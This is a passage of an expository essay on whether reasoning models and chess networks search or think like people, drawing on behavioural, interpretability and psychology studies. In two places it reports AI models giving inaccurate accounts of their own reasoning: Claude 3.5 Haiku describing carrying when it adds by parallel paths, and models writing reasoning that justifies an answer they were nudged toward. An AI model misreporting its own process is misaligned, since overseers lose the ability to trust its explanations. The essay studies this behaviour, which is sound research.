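Carrying is a better test, because 27 + 15 takes no more space to write than 21 + 15. People were reliably slower when a problem in digits needed a carry, but not when the problem was in words. The larger model reproduced this pattern more closely than the smaller one, which makes it harder to dismiss the match as general wordiness. Still, any method that adds digit by digit needs an extra step to carry, so the match doesn't point to a specifically human procedure.

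Hu and Wang also summarize another 2026 study, by Hu and other colleagues, of distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model. The average correlation with people's times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students. This counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because if imitating worked solutions were enough to produce the match, the students should have matched people as closely as their teachers did. The students did match people to some extent, though, so imitation may be part of the explanation. The gap may also reflect model size, since distilled models are usually smaller than their teachers and different problems may be hard for a weaker model.

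Arthur chose a task in which a model can't easily recognize a hard problem by its form. Each of 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. Choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence is called abductive reasoning. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The right answer was that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one was that he jumped up in front of everyone.

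Arthur collected answers from 120 people and adjusted for item length, which alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After this adjustment, the correlation between trace length and response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging over 25 runs raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, presumably because a single run is as noisy as a single person's response time. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, also reached 0.20, and R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher. Some of the correlation may therefore come from ordinary language modeling rather than training to reason.

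The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used Italian judgments about made-up words. In one experiment, people and models had to decide whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In another, they matched a made-up word to one of two real ones. The paper reports eight tests of whether trace length rose with people's response time, four on R1 and four on OpenAI's o4-mini. Only one, on o4-mini, found a reliable correlation, of just 0.28. Eight tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive.

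However, each test had only 50 items, so a correlation much below 0.28 could not have passed the threshold. The tests could have missed a match as weak as the weakest one Arthur found. If there really is no match, that would fit the modest claim about problem demands, because guessing what a made-up word means depends on associations with its letters and sounds, not on working through steps. Models also receive the word in different pieces from those a reader would notice. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe".

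### Knowing when to stop

The same problems can be hard for two systems even if they spend their effort differently on each one. Wang therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' traces were about a quarter longer in failed attempts than in successful ones. The failed traces also contained more expressions like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length.

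Some of the people probably gave up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Wang explains the contrast with a rule for deciding whether more thought is worthwhile. Let V(s_t) be the value of stopping with the best answer available after t units of thought, and let κ be the cost of one more unit. It is worth continuing as long as

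the expected value of V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) is greater than κ.

Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 100 points to someone, and another minute would raise their chance of solving it by 2 percentage points. The extra minute adds 2 points on average, so they should stop if the time and effort are worth 3 points to them. A model may face almost no penalty for continuing. R1-Zero's training, for example, did not penalize length, so it did little to train the model to abandon hopeless attempts.

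This is a difference in procedure, because deciding when to stop is part of a search's choice rule, and a correlation across problems can't detect it. The evidence is limited, however, because each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare models that solved a puzzle with other models that failed it. The data also don't identify individual people. A set of intuitive-reasoning problems gave similar results. On a relational-reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the groups separately. An analysis of the problems they shared still found a difference between people and models, but each model had made only five to eight errors there.

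*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models reach a decision in a simple game. A player has four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. If button A shows red on the first press, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5% (0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5)). A second red from A raises it to about 52%.

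The game separates two skills, choosing which button to press and drawing the right conclusion from the results. The 46 people who completed the experiment named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with about 68% for a perfect player. When models reasoned longer, their losses from wrong conclusions fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor button choices fell by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons. This was true even of GPT-OSS-20B, which at high effort wrote more tokens when choosing a button than when drawing its conclusion.

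Guiomar and colleagues also fitted parameters that describe each player's strategy. One, β, measures how quickly evidence loses weight as it ages. When β is positive, evidence from k presses ago has a weight of e^(−βk), so with β = 0.5, a result from two presses ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. Other parameters describe how closely choices follow the evidence. When the models reasoned for longer, their strategies became more like people's, especially in how they drew conclusions.

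This comparison is better evidence of the procedure a model uses than token counts are, but people play this game fairly well, so a model that simply improves will also tend to look more human. It would be stronger evidence of a shared procedure if the model adopted a human habit that lowers its score.

### Where models and people go wrong

Two good solvers will agree on most right answers however they work, so shared mistakes are more informative. In the abductive task, Arthur found that people were right 82.5% of the time on the items R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. The share of all models that solved an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after adjusting for length. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models reason about the items and haven't memorized them. But there were only two options, so 47.8% is no better than guessing. Some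 of the items R1 got wrong may be ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer, and such flaws will produce shared errors even in solvers that work differently.

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure that many people found less human. They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

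A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution first went wrong. On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. So trace length increases with difficulty only while a model can handle the problems, and a study that uses only manageable problems will not show the later decline.

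The sudden collapse looks like evidence that the models had no general procedure, because someone who understands the method for five disks can apply it to ten. But a solver that knows the method and occasionally slips would also collapse. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single slip ruins the solution:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
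| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

We can test this explanation by looking at where the first mistakes occur. If slips are equally likely at every move, a solver that completes 127 moves on a small puzzle should usually get at least that far on a large one. A much earlier first mistake on large puzzles would mean that size itself disrupts the procedure.

Critics of the study also objected that models can write only a limited amount. If each move takes about ten tokens, a list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 65,536 that DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero. A model with that limit would fail however well it understood the puzzle. But the list for ten disks needs only about 10,000 tokens, so a failure there needs another explanation.

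Another reply was that models should be allowed to use tools. A model that can run code doesn't have to list the moves itself, because a short program can generate them for any number of disks. Writing that program shows that the model can state the general method, even if its failure to list the moves might suggest otherwise. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model may be recalling the program from its training data. And when the program runs, ordinary software carries out the procedure instead of the model.

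People would also struggle to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and they would want a computer or at least a pencil. Calling the collapse inhuman would require comparing the models with people working under the same limits. The problem sizes at which the study's models failed in early 2025 are also a poor guide to what current models can do, since reasoning models in 2026 produced research-level proofs that took hours of computing.

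Models can also give the same right answers as people for different reasons. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including Melanie Mitchell, gave reasoning models analogy puzzles on colored grids and asked for the rule as well as the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules more often relied on surface features of the grids and less often expressed the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest object", and the largest object in every example happens to be red. The rule "keep the red object" then gives the same answers until a puzzle contains a large blue object and a small red one. A model may not have used the rule it stated, so its answers to puzzles where the two rules disagree would be the decisive evidence.

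De Varda and colleagues compared two systems whose procedures are both unknown, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues tested a specific search procedure against alternatives. The match de Varda and colleagues found between people and models is good evidence that the same features of a problem increase the effort it requires from both. It is only weak evidence that they share a procedure, because the study had no rival procedures whose predictions the data could rule out.

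## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers who have a network's weights can look for its procedure more directly, in the activations, usually in two steps.

The first step is to read information out of the network's activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from them, such as which move a chess network will play on its next turn. If it predicts well on new examples, and much better than a probe trained on a network with random weights, the activations contain that fact. But a network can contain information that it never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, advises care about what one concludes from the presence of information alone. The second step is therefore to change the activations and see how the output changes.

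Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, took both steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which predates Anthropic's reasoning models. A single neuron is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so they first built a substitute for part of the network that breaks its activations down into 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognizable concept. They then prompted the model with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it did work out the state before the capital. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas was also active.

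The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published are successes. These examples show that a mechanism exists in the model, but not how often the model uses it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The couplet mentioned earlier began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the model's candidates for the final word included "rabbit" and "habit". These candidates also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, since "rabbit" made a comparison with "like" more probable. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined,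 so the model may sometimes improvise, or the method may miss some plans.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines rhyming with each word, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This worked across the models, though less well in those that rhymed badly to begin with. For example, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

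To test whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although the line it had to rhyme with was gone. The researchers also found planning in ordinary answers. When they steered a model from a noun like "eye" toward one like "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

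These experiments show planning, in the sense that a model selects a goal and then chooses words that lead to it. They are weaker evidence of search, because nobody has shown that the model drafts a line for each candidate and compares the results. A simple program that picks a rhyme from a dictionary and then fills in the line would also plan in this sense.

Such planning could also affect a chain of thought. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Newer reasoning models have done the same. In these cases, the model probably chose the answer first and then wrote reasoning that led to it, much as it chooses a rhyme and then writes a line that ends with it.

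### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it does two calculations in parallel. One roughly combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the exact last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but the features behind its answer showed the two parallel paths instead. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors in training, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write.

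The model gave this account after it had answered in one word, so the finding applies most directly to explanations given after the answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers, the carrying takes place in the text, even if the network got the 15 from something like a lookup table. Likewise, Hu and Wang's finding that reasoning models use more tokens when a sum needs a carry is evidence of how models write out addition, but the network may have no carrying step of its own.

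The model doesn't propose sums and reject the wrong ones, so the two paths are not a search. It also hasn't simply memorized that 36 + 59 is 95, because the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations where the model has to predict a year. One citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

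### Strong chess without a search tree

Chess is a better test of search because programmers know exactly what a chess search looks like and can leave it out. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scored every legal move and chose the one with the highest score, without any software searching through the opponent's possible replies.

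It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memory can't explain the puzzle score. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Unlike a player with a plan, it sometimes switched from one way of winning to another when several moves all seemed certain to win, and sometimes it failed to win as a result. The researchers got around this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

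Since the network scores every legal move, it still searches one step deep, like the myopic player described earlier. Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Each program's network has one output that proposes moves and another that scores positions, and the program normally combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search. The table gives their ratings in a tournament between programs.

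| Program | Proposing a move directly | Scoring positions, without tree search | Tree search with 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Tree search still helps a lot. Leela with search is rated 566 points above its move proposals alone, a gap at which the stronger player can expect about 96% of the points in a match. But the proposals alone are already strong, because the network learns from tree search. Leela's developers have the program play itself using search, and they train the network to predict how many of the search's trials each move received.

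In the earlier example, move A looks better than move B at first but has a strong reply. An untrained network might assign 60% to A and 40% to B. The search finds the reply and uses, say, 300 of its 400 trials on B, so training moves the network toward 25% for A and 75% for B. In the next similar position, the network favors B immediately, and the search can use its time on later moves.

Jones (2021) studied this trade-off with AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones found that using more computation in training and less during play, or the reverse, can give the same performance. The Stockfish estimates used to train Ruoss and colleagues' network would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute. The network then used what it had learned from those searches each time it scored a move.

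A trained network can therefore contain the results of search without searching, as a player can learn an opening from a book. But chess has far too many positions for a network to store an answer to each, so it has to compute something when given a new one. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method. Their results show that the network learned to approximate Stockfish's estimates, but it could do this either by looking ahead internally or by recognizing patterns that usually go with a good outcome.

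### Look-ahead in the activations

The same year, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for look-ahead inside Leela's network. The network processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

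In one of the chess positions, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because it has looked ahead to the rook move, information about h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved. To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the network's calculation for the original.

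Doing this to the square where the player's next move would land reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average in the layer the researchers highlight, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

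This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would make it a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Interfering with the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, so it seems to represent more than one. Cruz also found traces of moves as late as the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak.

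However, the network's look-ahead doesn't resemble a general search procedure. A conventional program examines every position by the same rules, whereas how strongly a future move affected the network's choice of move depended on details such as whether the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed. Cruz also found that a probe could detect the opponent's replies even though changing the activations for those squares had little direct effect, which illustrates why researchers don't rely on probes alone.

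*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how a newer Leela network chooses moves. The researchers listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in a position. The two lists had few features in common, typically about 13 by their measure of overlap, and only about 3 when the network strongly favored one move. Interfering with a feature also affected others on the same list much more than those on the other list. The network thus evaluates its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. This gives it two ingredients of a search, a set of options and an evaluation of each. The separation is partly a result of the network's design, though, because its last stage calculates a separate score for every possible move.

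One of their examples shows how far this can be from a careful comparison of moves. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, and any program that checked the position after each legal move would have found it. The network gave this move a probability of 29%, less than the 36% it gave to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn that stood in front of White's king and had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability rose to 92%. Lin and colleagues attribute the initial low probability to features concerned with defense.

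### Finding the right move and playing another

That example fits a wider pattern reported in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). The researchers took the activations from each layer of Leela's network and passed them to the stage that normally turns the last layer's activations into a move. This showed which move the network would have played if its calculation had stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer's activations produced the right move, but the network's final move was different.

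Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles Leela solved, with somewhat smaller effects. In many cases the network switched away from the right move after its last exchange of information between squares. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87% of cases, and the network generally replaced it with a quieter move. The later layers seem to favor safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

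To test that explanation, the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. With the same change, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from generally bolder play, which chess puzzles reward, rather than from restoring solutions the network had discarded.

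Leela's training would not have taught it these mistakes directly. Sandmann and colleagues tried the forgotten puzzles with the tree search used in training, which put an average of 93% of its trials on the right move. The network had learned some of what such searches find, along with general habits that sometimes override it. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in language models playing four-in-a-row, whose traces included look-ahead that had little effect on their moves.

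### Learning to search a graph

Chess networks show what kind of look-ahead can develop in a complicated game, but their procedures are hard to describe in full. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a simpler problem. The network is given a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them, and must determine whether a path leads from one given point to another.

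*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that a small transformer can learn to search a graph of connected points if it is given the right training examples. The network works out which points can be reached from every point at the same time. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. An early layer records each of these links. The next layer can combine them to record that A reaches C and C reaches E, and the layer after that can record that A reaches E. The distance covered grows exponentially with the number of layers. A person would more likely follow one route and turn back at a dead end, whereas the network doesn't need to turn back because it follows all the routes at once.

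*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points in a graph are connected if and only if the shortest route between any two connected points has at most 3^L links, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. The network learns an exact method if most of its training graphs are within this limit. Training graphs beyond the limit push it toward a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. In experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact method when the training graphs were kept within the limit.

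A third possibility is that the network recognizes an overall shape. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned to judge almost perfectly whether a route existed between two points in grid graphs, but did badly on new graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that a network can give the points of a grid something like map coordinates and use these to judge whether a route exists, without following one.

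A network that answers correctly could therefore be following every route, counting links or comparing coordinates, and it is an open question whether tests on activations can always identify which. In the 2024 study, larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and neither more parameters nor a written chain of thought solved the problem. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models would not learn to search reliably. But they had trained small transformers on this one task, so their result is weak evidence about what today's reasoning models can do.

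### Following several paths at once

In "soft thinking", the software feeds a language model a mixture of the likely tokens instead of picking one. If the next word is "add" with a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" with 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". In 2024, Hao and colleagues suggested that reasoning in continuous values like these could keep several possibilities open, and others developed theories of how it could amount to a parallel search. A model could then explore a search tree without writing out its branches.

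Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. For one of them, they collected nearly a million steps of soft thinking on AIME problems and compared the model's prediction after the mixture with its predictions after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the mixture was nearly identical to the one after the most likely token, and usually very different from the one after the second. Even when they set the mixture to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand, the second token's continuation faded after the first few layers.

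Soft thinking also did worse than ordinary sampling. Across eight tests, a model distilled from R1 averaged 78.5% with ordinary sampling and 72.1% with soft thinking, close to the 71.6% it got by always choosing the most likely token. Adding randomness to the mixtures improved the results. The experiment doesn't rule out that a model trained on mixtures could learn to keep several paths apart, because these models had learned to reason with one token at a time.

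A network clearly can do several things at once while calculating a single token or move, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds and Leela does when it compares candidate moves. Look-ahead, shortcuts and rules of thumb run in parallel and can conflict, which fits neither search nor human-like thinking. A textbook search program that had found a winning sacrifice would not play a quiet move instead, and few people would say they add 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately looking up its last digit.

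## Why the evidence may not single out one procedure

The studies described so far leave open whether a network that evaluates two chess moves in parallel is searching. A question like this can stay open for three reasons.

Sometimes the evidence is missing because companies withhold it. OpenAI knows whether o1 ran a tree search, and the leading companies have the raw traces that outsiders lack. The companies could answer such questions by publishing what they know.

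Evidence sometimes fits several incompatible answers, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. For example, either a tree search or a single long chain of thought could have produced o1's launch chart. A better experiment may distinguish between such answers, but in some cases no experiment of the available kind can.

Sometimes no fact would settle the question, which is called indeterminacy. Surveyors can agree on the exact height and shape of a 600-meter peak and still disagree about whether it is a hill or a mountain.

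The question is underdetermined if it has an answer but we lack the evidence to find it. If even knowing everything about the system wouldn't give us an answer, the question is indeterminate, and we need to make it more precise.

### What a machine's outputs can reveal

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, a different machine would have given the same results, even though a longer experiment could tell the two apart.

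Three boxes each have one button and one light. In the first, the light never comes on. The second counts the presses and turns the light on at press 1,001. Nobody can tell these two apart in 1,000 presses, and for any longer test there could be a box that counts higher. The third switches between two internal states at every press, but its light is off in both. No test of any length can distinguish it from the first box, because its internal state never affects the light.

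The experimenter can conclude more by knowing something about the box in advance. Suppose it has at most ten internal states. If the light stays off for ten presses, it will stay off forever, because by then the box must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat what it did before.

A language model's limited size can also rule out some procedures. A lookup table of minimax moves can imitate a search at noughts and crosses. But four-in-a-row has about 100,000 unfinished positions for each weight in a model with 120 billion weights. Such a model couldn't store a separate move for each position, so we can rule out a complete lookup table without looking inside the model. It could still use rules of thumb that cover many positions at once.

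### Pictures or propositions in the mind

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what underlies mental images. Allan Paivio, Roger Shepard and Stephen Kosslyn thought imagery was a distinct form of representation. Others, including Zenon Pylyshyn and Herbert Simon, thought one uniform format could account for all mental representation, as *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* recounts. On the second view, someone who imagines the letter R has something like a list of abstract statements, or propositions, about its lines and how they join.

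Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior could not settle the dispute over mental imagery. A representation does nothing until some process uses it, so experiments always test the two together. Two theories with different representations can therefore predict the same behavior if their processes also differ in the right way.

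Anderson's main example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard that asked people whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was tilted further, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. A program could work this way by storing the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turning the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and then comparing it with a stored grid.

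But a program can also store propositions about the letter's line segments, including the angle of each point from the letter's axis. At each step, this program changes the letter's orientation by the same small amount. If a step is 10 degrees, both programs need 12 steps for a letter tilted by 120 degrees. They give the same answers and can take the same time.

Anderson argues that it is no more arbitrary for the second program to change a number gradually than for the first to turn the grid gradually. The second program could subtract 120 at once, but a computer can also turn a grid by 180 degrees as easily as by 10. Both theories have to assume small steps to explain the reaction times.

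Anderson then proved a general result. Suppose a theory encodes a stimulus S as an internal state E(S), transforms that state by a process T, and turns the result into a response by a process D. Let f translate each internal state into a rival format, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. The rival theory encodes the stimulus as f(E(S)), transforms it by f T f⁻¹, and responds by D f⁻¹. Reading from right to left, its response is

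D f⁻¹ · f T f⁻¹ · f E(S) = D T E(S),

because each translation cancels the one before it. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. It also takes the same time if each of its steps is as fast as the corresponding step in the original.

The proof doesn't cover every rival. The new format has to preserve all the distinctions in the old one, so a format that left out a letter's tilt could not be used to imitate either program. A computer must also be able to translate the new format's states back into the old format.

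Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion. He denied that one can assume an invertible translation between the states of rival theories, and he argued that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. His objection has some force, because the rival theory that the proof guarantees may still use pictures. It may translate its propositions into a picture, turn the picture, and translate back, all in no extra time. Anderson accepts that the guaranteed version can be clumsy, but points out that a simpler one often exists, as it does for the letters.

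Anderson also thought that efficiency might narrow the choice. In experiments by Lynn Cooper and others, people recognized shapes with 24 corners as quickly as shapes with 6, whereas complexity seemed to slow them down when they matched verbal material. A theory with a single format could reproduce this only by assuming that people process words more slowly than they could, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". But he had doubts about the shape experiment, because the wrong alternatives for complex shapes differed from the original at more corners, so people could have caught them by remembering a smaller share of the shape. Even a clear result would show only that there are two formats, not that one of them is pictorial.

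Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data, which did not exist in 1978. Kosslyn (1994) later described brain scans in which imagining large and small objects activated different places, including parts of the medial occipital cortex, which handles vision. This is evidence that imagery uses some of the brain's visual machinery, and it is easier to explain if images are laid out in space. But the location of brain activity doesn't directly show what format the images are stored in. Anderson had similarly argued that the right hemisphere could specialize in visual tasks and still store propositions.

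Anderson did not conclude that psychologists should give up. Even when several models make the same predictions, those predictions can be wrong, and evidence against them is evidence against every model that makes them. In the four-in-a-row study, for example, Chen and colleagues found that language models' moves fit minimax badly, which is also evidence against any other procedure that would produce the same moves as minimax.

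### One at a time or all at once

A model has to discuss its options one after another in a written trace, but a network can evaluate several at once. Psychologists have tried since the 19th century to find out whether people evaluate options one at a time or several at once, and for a long time they relied on a test that could not distinguish between the two.

In 1966 Saul Sternberg reported that the time people take to search their short-term memory for an item rises linearly with the number of items held there. This looks like serial search, in which each item adds the same amount of time, but *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why it might not be. The table gives average times for three ways of checking every item on a list. A rate of 1 per second means that a check takes one second on average, though the time varies from trial to trial.

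| Items | One at a time, each at rate 1 | All at once, each at rate 1 | All at once, sharing a total rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 3 seconds | 1.83 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 2.08 seconds | 4 seconds |

Sternberg's straight line was evidence against the kind of parallel checking in the third column, where the times level off, but not against a parallel process with limited capacity, as in the last column, which spreads its effort over the unfinished items. Times that stay flat as items are added are more informative than times that rise, and can be strong evidence of parallel checking.

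A serial process can produce even the times in the third column if we look only at lists of one length. Suppose someone checks items A and B at once, each at a rate of 1 per second, and any unfinished check is equally likely to finish at every moment. With both checks running, the first finishes after half a second on average. The other then takes one more second on average, because it is no closer to finishing than when it began.

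Now suppose that someone else picks A or B at random, checks it at rate 2, and then checks the other at rate 1. The averages are again half a second and one more second. The two processes agree on more than the averages. For the parallel process, the probability density for A finishing at time t₁ and B at a later time t₂ is

e^(−t₁) × e^(−t₂).

For the serial process, it is the chance of starting with A, times the density for each of the two stages:

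½ × 2e^(−2t₁) × e^(−(t₂ − t₁)) = e^(−t₁) × e^(−t₂).

Each pair of finishing times has the same probability under both processes, so even repeating the experiment a million times would not distinguish them. Townsend analyzed systems of this kind by the early 1970s in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment.

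A different experiment can separate them. The researcher makes each item harder to check independently, for instance by blurring it. Suppose a sharp item takes exactly one second and a blurred one takes two:

| Process | Both sharp | One blurred | Both blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| All at once, waiting for both | 1 second | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
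| All at once, stopping at the first to finish | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |

In the serial process, blurring the second item adds as much time as blurring the first. If the person processes the items in parallel and must finish both, the second blur adds less, because the two delays overlap. If finishing either one is enough, the second blur adds more. According to Townsend, independent parallel processes also show these patterns when processing times vary from trial to trial.

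The test assumes that blurring an item affects only the time spent on that item. The serial process that imitated the parallel one can still do so only if blurring B also slows the check of A. A researcher who finds that implausible can reject that serial process. Townsend admits that every such method needs assumptions, and so recommends using more than one method.

Researchers can test assumptions about a network more directly than reaction times allow, by changing one part and observing the others. Lin and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence that Leela evaluates candidate moves separately and in parallel.

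### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether seeing every number inside a network is enough to identify its procedure, even if its outputs are not. They used networks small enough for them to check a very large number of possible explanations. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

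A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It can check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then output 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Or it can check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. So it makes sense to ask which method the network learned.

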